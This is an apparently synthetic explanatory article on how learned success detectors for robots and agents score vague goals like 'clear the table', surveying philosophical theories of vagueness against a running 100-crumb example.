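# Vague instructions and how learned goal classifiers should score borderline success

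## How a learned goal classifier works and where vagueness enters

A goal classifier, or success detector, is a learned model that takes an observation of the world, usually together with an instruction, and outputs a score for whether the observed state meets the goal. Engineers train these models because most everyday goals are hard to define in code. A programmer can write an exact test for "the door stands open by more than 60 degrees", but nobody has one for "the table is clear". A household robot told to clear a table still needs a signal that the job is finished, so engineers collect pictures of clear and cluttered tables and train a neural network to tell them apart.

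The word "clear" is vague. A table with no crumbs on it is clear and one with a hundred is not, but for some tables in between, a competent English speaker who looked closely in good light would not know whether to call them clear. The classifier outputs a number for those tables too, and another part of the system then acts on it.

### From instruction to score

An instructor gives an instruction, and someone then collects observations, usually camera images, each labeled as a success or failure. Training adjusts a network until its output, a number between 0 and 1, is near 1 for the successes and near 0 for the failures. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which for a score of p is −log p when the label is success and −log(1 − p) when the label is failure. A confident mistake therefore gets a very large penalty, while a score of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.69 either way. When near-identical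 images have mixed labels, the score with the lowest average penalty is the fraction of them labeled as successes.

Early goal classifiers needed many labels for each new goal. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, wanted a robot to learn a goal from a few pictures. They first gathered examples of success and failure for many different tasks. In each round of training, the network received a few successes from one task, adjusted its parameters by a step of gradient descent, and was then tested on other examples from the same task, including failures. They used the test error to update the network's starting parameters for the next round. Over many rounds, the network learned what goals tend to have in common, for instance that the relative position of objects matters and the pose of the robot arm does not. It could then learn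 a new goal, such as a fork to the right of a plate, from five pictures of success and no examples of failure.

Xie and colleagues found that using the network's raw probability as the reward worked reasonably well, but that the probabilities were often unreliable. They therefore chose a threshold by testing on separate validation tasks. The robot earned 0 below the threshold and the predicted probability above it. If the threshold were 0.7, a state with a score of 0.69 would earn nothing and a state with a score of 0.71 would earn 0.71.

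*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) shows that examples of success don't fully determine how a state should be scored. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a state counts as a success equals its frequency among successes, times the overall success rate, divided by its overall frequency. The examples supply only the frequency among successes. In the paper's illustration, a person puts things away on shelves at eye level, while the robot's own data come mostly from shelves near the floor. Unless the designer corrects for this difference, the robot will treat high shelves as better tidying. Similarly, if the instructor photographs only spotless tables, the photographs don't determine what a table with a few crumbs should score.

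By 2026 the usual detector is a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. It takes the instruction as input, so it no longer needs separate training for each goal. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes an open example. Its inputs are the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from a video of the attempt and the last frame from any other camera. In one pass it produces a raw value z₁ for the word "true" and z₀ for the word "false". Apart from two tiny correction terms, the success probability is e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₀/T) + e^(z₁/T)), where T is a constant, set to 0.9 by fitting on validation data. The probability is 0.5 when the two values are equal and about 0.75 when z₁ is greater than z₀ by 1.

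Detectors differ in what their outputs measure. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 114 methods by what each output indicates: whether the task is done (or about to fail), how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, how much time or reward remains, or some combination of these. RoboJev's output indicates whether the task is done, and Chen notes that it does not measure progress. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) looked at roughly 150 robot "verifiers", a broader class that includes human judges and hand-written rules. They point out that a single success-or-failure label is insufficient because performance in the physical world often varies continuously.

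### What systems do with the score

Xie and colleagues used the score as a reward, the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to increase. Chen's release includes a similar tool, which sets the reward by comparing the probability at the end of an attempt with a threshold. Chen has not yet measured what a robot learns from this tool.

A score can also be used to filter data. Liang and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. With the better evaluators, the top 10% of attempts by final score contained roughly twice as large a share of fully completed attempts as a random selection did. Filtering needs only a sensible ranking, so scores that would make a poor reward can still work as a filter.

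The third use is as a stopping rule. Xie and colleagues had their robot arrange several objects by working on one subtask until its classifier reported success, then moving to the next. Google DeepMind's robot models do much the same on a larger scale. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) say that success detection lets a robot choose between retrying a step and going on. Outside robotics, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent describes a command that sets a completion condition. A model checks the condition after each turn, and the agent starts another turn if it isn't met. The documentation recommends the command for work with "a verifiable end state", and one of its examples is splitting a large file into focused modules until each is under a size budget. The size budget is a precise cutoff, and a user who left it out would give the checking model only the vague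 goal of splitting the file into "focused" modules.

In all of these jobs, as Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan observe in *FailBench* (2026), systems typically treat the detector's verdict as ground truth.

### Vagueness, tolerance and the sorites argument

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* characterises as cases that resist inquiry. For example, a man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and neither measuring him more precisely nor thinking harder about the word will settle the question. Some cases resist only one method of inquiry. It may be hard to tell by eye whether a boy is obese, but calculating his body mass index may settle it. The encyclopedia calls such cases "relative" and cases that no method could settle "absolute". A borderline state for a goal classifier is an absolute case, because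 the goal word neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the physical facts are known.

Vague words also seem to be tolerant, a term that comes from the philosopher Crispin Wright. If the word applies to one thing, it applies to anything that differs from it only minutely. One crumb makes no difference to whether a table is clear. That is hard to deny of any particular crumb, and it leads directly to the sorites argument (from the Greek for "heap"), which historians usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC:

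1. A table with no crumbs on it is clear.
2. If a table with n crumbs is clear, so is a table with n + 1 crumbs.
3. So a table with 1 crumb is clear, and so is one with 2, and so on, one crumb at a time.
4. So a table with 100 crumbs is clear.

Line 1 is true, line 4 is false, and the reasoning between them is ordinary logic, so line 2 seems false. But in classical logic, denying line 2 means accepting that for some number n, a table with n crumbs is clear and a table with one more is not, even though nobody can say what n is.

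The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes a version called the forced march, in which a speaker goes through the series in order and must give a verdict at each step. A classifier with a fixed threshold likewise returns yes or no for every picture. Its raw score may fall smoothly as crumbs accumulate, but at some point a single crumb moves the score across the threshold and flips the answer.

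The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science plots two curves for the word "tall". One is a step, where everyone above a fixed height is tall and nobody below it is. The other is an S-shaped slope, which results if the threshold is uncertain and follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Someone of 180 cm then counts as tall with probability 0.5, and someone of 185 cm with probability of about 0.84. The slope resembles a classifier's score, but it does not remove the need for a decision. The encyclopedia notes that even a two-class classifier needs a probability threshold, and that where to put it depends partly on utility, meaning how bad each kind of mistake would be.

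### Three causes of a middling score

Quite different situations can put a score near 0.5, and they call for different responses.

Suppose a cereal box hides one corner of the table from the camera. The table may be spotless, or that corner may be covered in crumbs, so 0.5 is a reasonable score until more evidence settles the question. Liang and colleagues labelled their videos for whether the task condition holds and, separately, whether the camera shows enough to judge it. None of the evaluators they tested could report that the decisive view was missing. Extra cameras did help. The comparison was possible for five evaluators with a separate input for each camera, and they performed better with a poor main view plus two other cameras than with a good main view alone. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluator for computer-use agents, which seeks further evidence itself when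 the outcome is unclear. To judge whether an agent has exported a document correctly, it opens the exported file and compares the contents with the original.

Suppose the instruction is "put the glasses on the table", and a pair of spectacles is already on the table while the tumblers are still in the cupboard. The job is done if "glasses" means the spectacles, but it has not begun if it means the tumblers. The instruction is ambiguous, which means it has more than one separate meaning. More photographs of the table would not change the score, but evidence from the instructor would help, since she can say which glasses she meant.

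In the remaining case, the table has 12 crumbs on it, all in plain view, and the instructor has only one meaning of "clear" in mind. The state is borderline, and more evidence would not change that. The instructor can still make a ruling ("twelve is fine"), which may be all the system needs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who settles an ambiguity stays within the literal meaning of her words, whereas a speaker who draws a line through borderline cases is taking a liberty with the word for some special purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the rival readings lie very close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". The disagreement is partly about terminology, but a practical difference remains. When the instructor is asked about the glasses, the system learns an intention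 she already had, whereas when she is asked about the twelfth crumb, she may have to form a new one.

These causes can also combine. Suppose someone moves the cereal box and the hidden corner turns out to hold the last of exactly 12 crumbs. The score stays at 0.5, but for a new reason. Existing systems mostly do not distinguish these reasons. Graesser and Xu list occlusion, poor lighting and ambiguous instructions among the things that make success hard to detect, but not borderline states. *VeriCUA* (2026) has a judge for computer agents that marks each criterion as success, failure or uncertain. This is an improvement on two verdicts, but the judge's instructions tie all three to the evidence provided, so a fully visible borderline state has no verdict of its own. In Chen's test set, one annotator marked 65 of 200 videos from the robotics community as unclear. Chen discusses them as outcomes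 that the video does not show, but we cannot tell from a single label how many were borderline instead.

Vagueness is separate from plain error. Liang and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told to wipe away a stain, sweeps a rag across the table, and stops with the stain still there. A detector that responds to the motion will output a high or middling score, but the final state is a clear failure, and a better detector would give it a low score.

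### One hundred crumbs on a table

For example, suppose the instruction is "clear the crumbs off the table", and the table has 100 crumbs on it. A cutoff makes "clear" precise by setting the largest number of crumbs a clear table can have. A cutoff is admissible, meaning it is an acceptable way to make the word precise, if it gets every obvious case right. A cutoff of 90 is not admissible because it would count a filthy table as clear. Assume that exactly ten cutoffs are admissible: 2 crumbs, 4, 6, and so on up to 20.

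A table with 12 crumbs satisfies five of the ten cutoffs (12, 14, 16, 18 and 20) and fails the other five (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10). A table with 2 crumbs satisfies all ten, and a table with 21 satisfies none.

| Crumbs left | Admissible cutoffs satisfied | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10 | clear success |
| 3 or 4 | 9 | borderline |
| 11 or 12 | 5 | borderline |
| 19 or 20 | 1 | borderline |
| 21 to 100 | 0 | clear failure |

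Adding or removing one crumb changes at most one of the ten verdicts. This is part of why tolerance is appealing, even though every cutoff on the list violates it at some point.

A half-finished task can be a clear failure, and a borderline case can be mostly finished. With 50 crumbs left, the robot has done half the work, but the table fails every admissible cutoff. With 12 left, the table is borderline, though the robot has done 88 per cent of the work. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that their model sorts video frames into five brackets of progress with 57.4 per cent accuracy. If progress meant the share of crumbs removed, the top bracket, from 80 to 100 per cent, would run from 20 crumbs left to none, so it would contain every borderline state as well as every clear success.

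The example simplifies by giving the borderline region sharp edges, one between 2 and 3 crumbs and the other between 20 and 21. For real words, the start of the borderline region is itself unclear, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Real crumbs also differ in size, and the word "clear" doesn't determine how many specks equal one crust.

A more basic objection is that words like "clear" may not be vague at all. Weicker and Schulz asked adults and young children to select pictures that matched "clean" and "dirty", and found that such words have a fixed minimum or maximum standard and produce no borderline cases. If "clear" works like "clean", a single crumb is enough for failure and the only admissible cutoff is zero. People do call tables clear when they have a crumb or two on them, which defenders of fixed standards explain as loose talk. Dinges (2023), in *Absolute gradable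 adjectives and loose talk*, disputes that defence. A classifier's designer probably doesn't need to settle this dispute, because if the instructor was speaking loosely, she wanted a table close enough to crumb-free, and "close enough" also has borderline cases.

The designer must decide in advance how to score the table if the robot stops with 12 crumbs left. A hard boundary sets one cutoff, so if that cutoff is 12 crumbs, this table earns the full reward and a table with 13 earns nothing. A strict boundary accepts only definite successes, so the robot has to keep working until at most 2 crumbs remain. A calibrated score matches the share of people who would call the table clear, so it is 0.5 if half would. Deference leaves the decision to the instructor. The choice depends partly on what it means for a state to be borderline, and philosophers disagree about that, including about whether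 "clear" has a true cutoff that nobody can find.

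## What rival theories of vagueness say about a borderline state

Suppose the robot stops with 12 crumbs left on the table, all in plain view. Is the sentence "the table is clear" true? Philosophers have given at least six answers. Some say it is true or false but nobody can know which. Others say it is neither, or both, or true to some degree. Still others say the answer depends on the speaker's interests, or on a decision that nobody has made yet. Each answer includes an account of what goes wrong in the sorites argument, and each has drawbacks.

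### A cutoff that nobody can find

Epistemicism, defended most famously by Timothy Williamson, is the view that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On this view, the word "clear" has an exact cutoff, so a table with 12 crumbs either is clear or isn't, but people cannot find out which in such a borderline case. Vague language therefore needs no change to classical logic or to bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

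Wright (1995) says in *The epistemic conception of vagueness* that an epistemicist must explain both why anyone should believe that sharp cutoffs exist and why nobody can locate them, or even has a clear idea of what locating one would involve.

The case for the cutoffs is mostly logical. In classical logic, as the sorites argument showed, some single crumb has to make the difference. Another argument is directed against the idea that "the table is clear" could be neither true nor false. The sentence is true if and only if the table is clear, and false if and only if the table is not clear. If the sentence isn't true, then the table isn't clear. If it isn't false either, then it is not the case that the table isn't clear, which is a contradiction. Anyone who wants a gap between truth and falsity has to reject one of these steps.

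Williamson explains our ignorance of the cutoff by a margin for error. Suppose that the cutoff is 12 crumbs, and someone looks at a table with 12 and judges that it is clear. She is right, but only by luck, because she would have made the same judgement about 13 crumbs and been wrong, so she doesn't know that the table is clear. A person can know that a table is clear only if tables with slightly more crumbs are clear too, which rules out this knowledge right at the cutoff. Williamson holds that the way speakers use the word "clear" determines where the cutoff is, through a relation too complicated for anyone to work out.

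Critics have attacked both parts of this. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for most of their paper that the cutoffs exist, but argue that Williamson hasn't adequately explained why we can't know them. His explanation relies on a principle about when beliefs about language are safe enough from error to count as knowledge.

The other objection is that it is hard to see how usage could make either verdict true, since speakers are as reluctant to say that the 12-crumb table is clear as they are to say that it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Williamson's reply that truth and falsity are not symmetrical, because a statement is false whenever nothing makes it true. Evenly balanced usage therefore makes "the table is clear" false. This reply seems to conflict with epistemicism, because anyone who knew that usage was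 evenly balanced at 12 crumbs could work out that the table isn't clear, and epistemicists think nobody can know that. They can answer that nobody knows the whole pattern of usage. But then, the encyclopedia objects, the unknowable cutoff depends on unknowable facts about usage, through a rule that is also unknowable.

Our reluctance to judge borderline cases also doesn't look much like ignorance. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares two questions that most people would decline to answer: whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. We lack information about distant life, but even someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass wouldn't want to say yes or no. Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, blames much of the resistance to hidden cutoffs on an assumption that truths must be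 knowable to us. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for Dorr's contrast, because people accept that the truth about distant life may be unknowable and still react differently to the glass.

### True on every admissible cutoff, or on at least one

Supervaluationists think the meaning of "clear" is incomplete. Speakers have settled that 2 crumbs are few enough and that 21 are too many, but not the cases in between. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible cutoff, false if false on every admissible cutoff, and otherwise neither. In the running example, the table with 12 crumbs counts as clear on five of the ten admissible cutoffs, so "the table is clear" is neither true nor false.

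An alternative to using all the cutoffs at once is to add a third truth value, "indeterminate". In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine argued that truth tables extended in this way cannot handle penumbral connection, his term for the logical relations between borderline statements. Suppose one borderline table has 12 crumbs and another has 11. "The first is clear and the second isn't" must be false, because the first table has more crumbs. But "the first is clear" and "the second isn't clear" are both indeterminate, and the usual three-valued rule makes a conjunction of two indeterminate statements indeterminate. On the supervaluationist's method the conjunction is false, because no cutoff admits 12 crumbs and excludes 11.

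The same method keeps every theorem of classical logic. "The table is clear or it isn't" is true because it holds on every admissible cutoff, even though neither half is true. The method also answers the sorites paradox. The claim that one more crumb never makes a difference is false on every admissible cutoff, though which crumb makes the difference depends on the cutoff.

This answer means accepting that there is a number n such that a table with n crumbs is clear and a table with n + 1 is not, while denying that this is true of any particular number, such as 2 or 4. Supervaluationists distinguish "it is true that there is some cutoff" from "there is some cutoff of which it is true that it is the cutoff". They accept only the first, and say that only the second would amount to a sharp boundary. Rosanna Keefe, who wrote a book-length defence of the theory, grants that accepting only the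 first is counterintuitive, but argues that the theory does better overall than its rivals. This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on how well the rival theories do.

Supervaluationism also has logical drawbacks. Supervaluationists have to reject the first step of the epistemicist's short argument, that "the table is clear" is true if and only if the table is clear. They accept only the weaker claim that each side follows from the other. Some ordinary ways of reasoning also fail once the language contains the word "definitely". If "the table is clear" is true, so is "the table is definitely clear", which means the second follows from the first. Classical logic would then let us infer "the table is not clear" from "the table is not definitely clear". But with 12 crumbs left, the premise is true and the conclusion is neither true nor false.

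Subvaluationism, the counterpart of supervaluationism, counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one admissible cutoff, and false if it is false on at least one. For a table with 12 crumbs, "the table is clear" and "the table is not clear" are then both true. But "the table is clear and not clear" isn't true, because no cutoff makes both halves true. So a subvaluationist can accept two statements without accepting their conjunction. This also blocks the step-by-step sorites argument, which works only if all its steps are true on the same cutoff. Each step is true on some cutoff, but no cutoff makes them all true.

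Most philosophers find true contradictions harder to accept than gaps, but the evidence from ordinary speech doesn't clearly favour gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments suggest that people describe borderline cases as "both" about as readily as "neither". Gaps have more support in other areas of philosophy, such as work on fiction and on statements about the future, which may explain why supervaluationism is so much more popular than its counterpart, subvaluationism.

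### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists would say that the 12-crumb table is partly clear, so it is partly true to call it clear. They replace the two truth values with a scale from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). One simple way to assign degrees is to use the share of admissible cutoffs that a table satisfies. "The table is clear" then has degree 1 at 2 crumbs, 0.5 at 12 and 0 at 21.

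Degrees of truth explain why the sorites is so persuasive. The argument has a hundred steps of the form "if a table with n crumbs is clear, so is a table with n + 1". In a standard fuzzy logic, due to Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of full truth by however much less true its second half is than its first. Ninety of the steps involve no drop and are completely true. The other ten, such as the step from 12 crumbs to 13, are true to degree 0.9. Every step is therefore true or nearly true, but the ten losses of 0.1 add up to 1, the full difference between truth and falsity.

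Fuzzy logic gives implausible results for compound sentences. It gives a conjunction the degree of truth of its less true half, and a disjunction ("or") that of its truer half. At 12 crumbs, "the table is clear and not clear" therefore has degree 0.5, as does "the table is clear or not clear". Fine's point about penumbral connection applies here too, since "the table with 12 crumbs is clear and the table with 11 isn't" gets 0.5 when it ought to get 0. Also, a speaker who doesn't want to call a man tall, or to call him average in height, will readily say that he is one or the other. Under the fuzzy rule, this hedged statement is no truer than its truer half, so it is hard to explain why people are more willing to make it.

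Dorothy Edgington's degree theory avoids these results. Her degrees, which she calls verities, behave like probabilities, so the verity of a compound sentence doesn't depend only on the verities of its parts. "Clear and not clear" gets 0, "clear or not clear" gets 1, and the sentence about the two tables gets 0. The account of the sorites still works, because the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of 1 by as much as the sum of its premises' shortfalls. Ten premises that each fall short by 0.1 can therefore lead to a conclusion with verity 0.

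However, a degree theory has to explain what it means for a sentence to be 0.5 true, and why the number is 0.5 rather than 0.47. In the crumb example the numbers come from a stipulated list of ten cutoffs, but real words don't come with such a list. It is also doubtful that all sentences fall on a single scale. A table with 12 crumbs and a table with a faint ring from a coffee cup may both be borderline without either being a clearer case than the other. Nicholas Smith, who defends degrees of truth at length, combines them with the supervaluationist's idea that a vague word has many acceptable interpretations. This reduces the need to find one right number, but it doesn't explain what a degree of truth is. For that, Smith relies on the idea that properties like baldness themselves come in degrees.

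### Cutoffs as voters

Several of these theories turn out to belong to one family. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, use the mathematics of group judgement, in which each way of making a language precise is in effect a voter. A voter gives every sentence a verdict of true or false, and its verdicts are logically consistent. A theory of vagueness is then a rule for turning all the votes into one overall verdict. (The voters are interpretations of words. Votes among the people who label pictures are a separate matter.)

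Majority rule is the obvious candidate, but under it two descriptions can each win a vote while their conjunction loses. Suppose "dry" is vague as well as "clear", and three voters judge a table with a few crumbs and a little moisture on it. The table is both clear and dry by the first voter's standards, clear but not dry by the second's, and dry but not clear by the third's.

| | Clear | Dry | Clear and dry |
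|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | true | true | true |
| Voter 2 | true | false | false |
| Voter 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| All voters must agree (supervaluationism) | neither | neither | neither |
| One voter is enough (subvaluationism) | both | both | both |
| Voter 1 decides (epistemicism, if voter 1 is correct) | true | true | true |

Two of the three voters accept "clear", and two accept "dry", but only one accepts "clear and dry". So a majority accepts each sentence but rejects their conjunction, although each voter is consistent.

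To find out which rules avoid this sort of thing, List and colleagues set out five conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of consistent votes.
2. Consequence-closed truth: anything that follows logically from true sentences also counts as true.
3. Global unanimity preservation: if all the voters agree about every sentence, the overall verdict is the one they share.
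4. Sentence-wise independence: the verdict on a sentence depends only on the votes on that sentence.
5. Sensitivity: for each voter there is some situation in which changing that voter's verdicts changes the result.

Their first theorem is that the only rule that meets all five is supervaluationism, which counts a sentence as true when every voter accepts it.

By the fourth condition, whether a sentence counts as true depends only on which set of voters accepts it, so the core of the proof is to ask which sets win. The same sets must win for every sentence. Suppose two different sets each win. Let the voters in the first accept "clear" and those in the second accept "dry". Both sentences then count as true, so by the second condition "clear and dry" must too. Only voters in both sets accept it, so the overlap must itself be a winning set. We can repeat this until we reach the smallest winning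 set. Voters outside it never make any difference, which the fifth condition forbids, so it must contain everyone. Majority rule fails because its winning sets can overlap in a single voter, like voter 1 in the table, who cannot win alone.

List and colleagues derive subvaluationism by replacing the second condition. Under the new condition, if a sentence must be false when certain others are all false, it can't count as true unless at least one of those others does. For example, if neither "clear" nor "dry" counts as true, "clear or dry" can't count as true. The only rule that meets this condition and the other four counts a sentence as true if it gets at least one vote.

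If we insist on classical truth, with neither gaps nor contradictions, no rule meets all the conditions. If we drop sensitivity, so that some voters may never matter, the only rules left are those in which one fixed voter decides everything. List and colleagues call this a dictatorship and point out that it has the structure of epistemicism, on which one way of drawing the line is correct and the others are irrelevant even though they seem just as good. The result follows from the same general theorem as Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. We can't tell from it which voter is the dictator, as an epistemicist would expect. Nor is it an argument for epistemicism, since an opponent can give up classical truth. It also requires a finite number of voters. With infinitely many, as there might be if we measured crumbs by weight, other rules can meet the same conditions, though the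 theorems about supervaluationism and subvaluationism still hold.

How strongly the theorems support supervaluationism depends on their conditions, two of which are open to dispute. Independence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the truth of a compound sentence depends on the truth of its parts. If we give up independence, we can settle simple sentences by unanimity and combine them with three-valued truth tables, which gives Strong Kleene logic. In that logic, "clear or not clear" is indeterminate at 12 crumbs, and some philosophers think this is the right result.

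The condition that the rule must work for every combination of votes is more doubtful in the crumb example. If voters disagree only about a number of crumbs, we can order them from the strictest cutoff to the most lenient, and those who accept "a table with n crumbs is clear" are always together at the lenient end. List and colleagues show that majority rule is consistent whenever voters line up like this for every sentence under consideration. With the ten cutoffs, the majority counts a table as clear with up to 10 crumbs and not clear with 13 or more, and the vote is tied at 11 and 12.

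However, this works only for simple sentences. "The cutoff is exactly 12" has one supporter, in the middle of the line. If we allow sentences like that, majority rule is inconsistent again, because nine of the ten voters reject each cutoff while all ten agree that one of the ten cutoffs is right. List and colleagues call the lining-up condition very demanding and see no reason to expect it where several vague words are involved. So majority rule is safe for verdicts about how many crumbs are too many, but not when those verdicts have to support further reasoning.

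### Interests and context

Standards for "clear" also change with the situation, as nearly everyone agrees. Twelve crumbs may not matter to someone putting down a laptop, but they matter a good deal to someone about to roll out pastry. Contextualists make the stronger claim that such shifts also happen from moment to moment as a person goes along a sorites series, and that they explain why we mistakenly find the argument convincing.

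In Delia Graff Fara's version, calling a table clear means roughly that it has too few crumbs to be significant, given the speaker's interests. One of those interests is efficiency. When the speaker compares a table with 12 crumbs to one with 13, the two are obviously similar, and treating them differently would take more effort than it is worth, so they count as the same for her present purposes. There is a sharp boundary, but it is never between the two tables she is considering, because comparing them moves it elsewhere.

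Diana Raffman's early work gives a psychological account of the change. A person going from blue patches to green ones must at some point switch her answer. Raffman suggests that the person's standard for the previous few patches switches at the same moment, so she never calls one patch blue and its neighbour green by the same standard. If so, when she turns around and goes back, she should keep saying "green" for some patches that she called blue on the way out. Raffman and two psychologists tested this prediction, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experiment confirmed it. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (Tzouvaras, 2026), a more recent and more formal proposal, places the change in the gaps when the observer isn't watching.

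Stewart Shapiro holds that a competent speaker may call the 12-crumb table clear, and that if her audience doesn't object, her judgement makes the statement true. Another speaker could have called the same table not clear without making a mistake.

Jason Stanley objects that we can state the sorites in a form where the meaning of the vague word can't shift. "If that table is clear, then that one is too, and if that one is, then that one is" contains the word "clear" only once, and phrases like "is too" normally carry over the meaning of the original word. For example, "Jack is tired now and Jill is too" can't be about two different times. Raffman replies that vague words are more flexible than "now". We can say "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", and the standard for "big" changes halfway through.

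Her reply may deal with Stanley's example, but there is a deeper difficulty. Moving standards explain why people never notice a boundary, but they don't settle what is true of the 12-crumb table while one speaker's interests stay fixed. Fara answers that there is then a sharp boundary the speaker can't find, so she must explain much the same things as other epistemicists. Raffman's later theory no longer relies on context and instead holds that a vague word has many permissible stopping places even in a single context. The 12-crumb table is clear relative to some of them and not clear relative to others. Each choice is arbitrary, so a speaker who stops at 10 and one who stops at 14 are both using the word correctly.

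### Indecision about where to draw the line

MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, argues from the way people talk about borderline cases that our hesitation over them is practical. Suppose Miguel is borderline tall and we know his exact height. It would be odd to say "Miguel might be tall", which suggests that we haven't measured him. It is natural to say "we could count Miguel as tall", or "I can't decide whether to count him as tall". When we lack information, for example about whether Miguel is taller than a distant pole, "might be" is natural and "could count as" is odd. On this view, there is no hidden fact about whether 12 crumbs are too many, because we haven't yet decided where to draw the line.

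On this view, calling a table clear partly describes the table and partly proposes a way of using the word. MacFarlane represents this with pairs of a possible state of the world and a possible cutoff. Suppose someone phones from the kitchen to say that the table is clear. If the listener accepts this, she rules out every pair in which the table has more crumbs than the cutoff allows. She hasn't yet ruled out any particular number of crumbs or any particular cutoff. If she later counts 12 crumbs, she is committed to a cutoff of at least 12. If she and the caller had already agreed on a cutoff of 6, she learns instead that there are at most 6 crumbs.

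The sorites then looks like a series of small proposals. MacFarlane compares it to planning a children's party. If you have agreed to buy at least 15 balloons, it is hard to find a reason to refuse 16, but at some point you must refuse or buy far too many. The meaning of a vague word allows a sharp line. MacFarlane's example is the 1,000-foot threshold for a mountain on official maps of Britain, which have to label each summit as a mountain or a hill. Usually we have no reason to be so exact. Since every complete plan would put the cutoff somewhere, we can accept that there is one without accepting any particular number, just as a class can know that somebody ate the cookies without knowing who.

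An epistemicist might answer that the evidence from speech only shows what speakers take for granted, and that they could be wrong about hidden cutoffs. An argument from Stephen Schiffer, which MacFarlane takes up, is harder to dismiss. Suppose Miguel is borderline tall, borderline bald, borderline smart and borderline funny. If each were an unknown fact with even odds, and the four were independent, the chance that he is all four would be one in sixteen, so we should be fairly confident that he isn't. But Schiffer says we are about as torn over the combination as over each part. If that is right, it counts against treating borderline cases as ordinary uncertainty, though the argument rests on Schiffer's own sense of how people react.

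One objection to MacFarlane is that thoughts can be vague even when nobody is speaking. A person alone in her kitchen can think that the table is clear without making a proposal to anyone. MacFarlane replies that she still has to decide how to apply the concept in her own reasoning. He accepts that if frogs and fish can't deliberate about their concepts, it makes no sense to call their thoughts either vague or precise. This consequence is strange, but it matters little when the speaker is a human giving an instruction.

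MacFarlane also separates being undecided from being indifferent. Someone who hasn't yet chosen between two brands of toothpaste differs from someone who has concluded that either will do. An instructor could likewise have no view yet on whether 12 crumbs count as clear, or have concluded that it doesn't matter.

### Where the borderline region begins

In the crumb example, the borderline region begins sharply between 2 crumbs and 3. In real language, "borderline" is itself vague (the higher-order vagueness mentioned earlier), so we can run a sorites argument on "definitely clear" as easily as on "clear".

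Sharp boundaries are a particular problem for supervaluationism, because its supporters wanted to avoid a sharp line between true and false. If a sentence is true only when every admissible cutoff makes it true, truth still stops at a sharp line between 2 crumbs and 3. Three-valued theories have the same problem at both ends of the borderline region. Degree theories let truth decline gradually, but there is still a last table for which "clear" is completely true, and each degree along the way has an exact boundary. Mark Sainsbury objects that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Williamson makes this one of his main arguments for epistemicism, reasoning that if we are going to have hidden boundaries anyway, we may as well accept the first one.

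One response is that the theorist's own terms, such as "admissible" or "indeterminate", are vague too. Michael Tye defends a three-valued theory this way. This avoids the false precision, but the theory then gives no definite answer near the edges of the borderline region, and a critic may feel that Tye has assumed what he was supposed to explain.

Epistemicists have the least to worry about, because they can treat "definitely clear" as another expression with a hidden cutoff. *Can vagueness cut out at any order* describes a framework of Williamson's in which a sentence is definitely true on one interpretation of the language if it is true on every interpretation within reach of that one. Suppose that the correct cutoff is 12 and that only neighbouring cutoffs on the list are within reach of each other, perhaps because speakers couldn't tell them apart. The cutoffs 10 and 14 are then within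 reach of 12, so a table is definitely clear if it has at most 10 crumbs, and definitely definitely clear if it has at most 8. Each further "definitely" lowers the limit by 2 until it reaches 2 crumbs, the lowest cutoff on the list.

MacFarlane's answer is partly similar. He says that at any point in a conversation there is an exact range of cutoffs the speakers haven't yet ruled out, but they needn't know where the range begins or ends. This brings back a hidden boundary, but the boundary is in what the speakers have so far accepted, which is much less mysterious than a hidden boundary in the meaning of "clear".

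Some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists. Wright now holds that there are no definite borderline cases, and Raffman thinks that calling a case borderline is always optional. She found that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. On the opposing view, a student who uses "noonish" but sees no borderline cases for it hasn't learned the word.

Fine has since given up the theory he made famous. In work from 2020 he argues that no case is borderline on its own. A person who goes through all the tables from 0 crumbs to 100 has to suspend judgement somewhere, but not at any particular table. To make this consistent, Fine rejects part of classical logic. He denies that all 101 tables are each either clear or not clear, because that would imply a sharp cutoff, but he doesn't deny it of any single table. Williamson objects that Fine's new logic rules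 out too many harmless inferences. If Fine is right, the table with 12 crumbs is borderline only as a member of some series of tables.

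## How each theory turns a borderline state into a score and a choice

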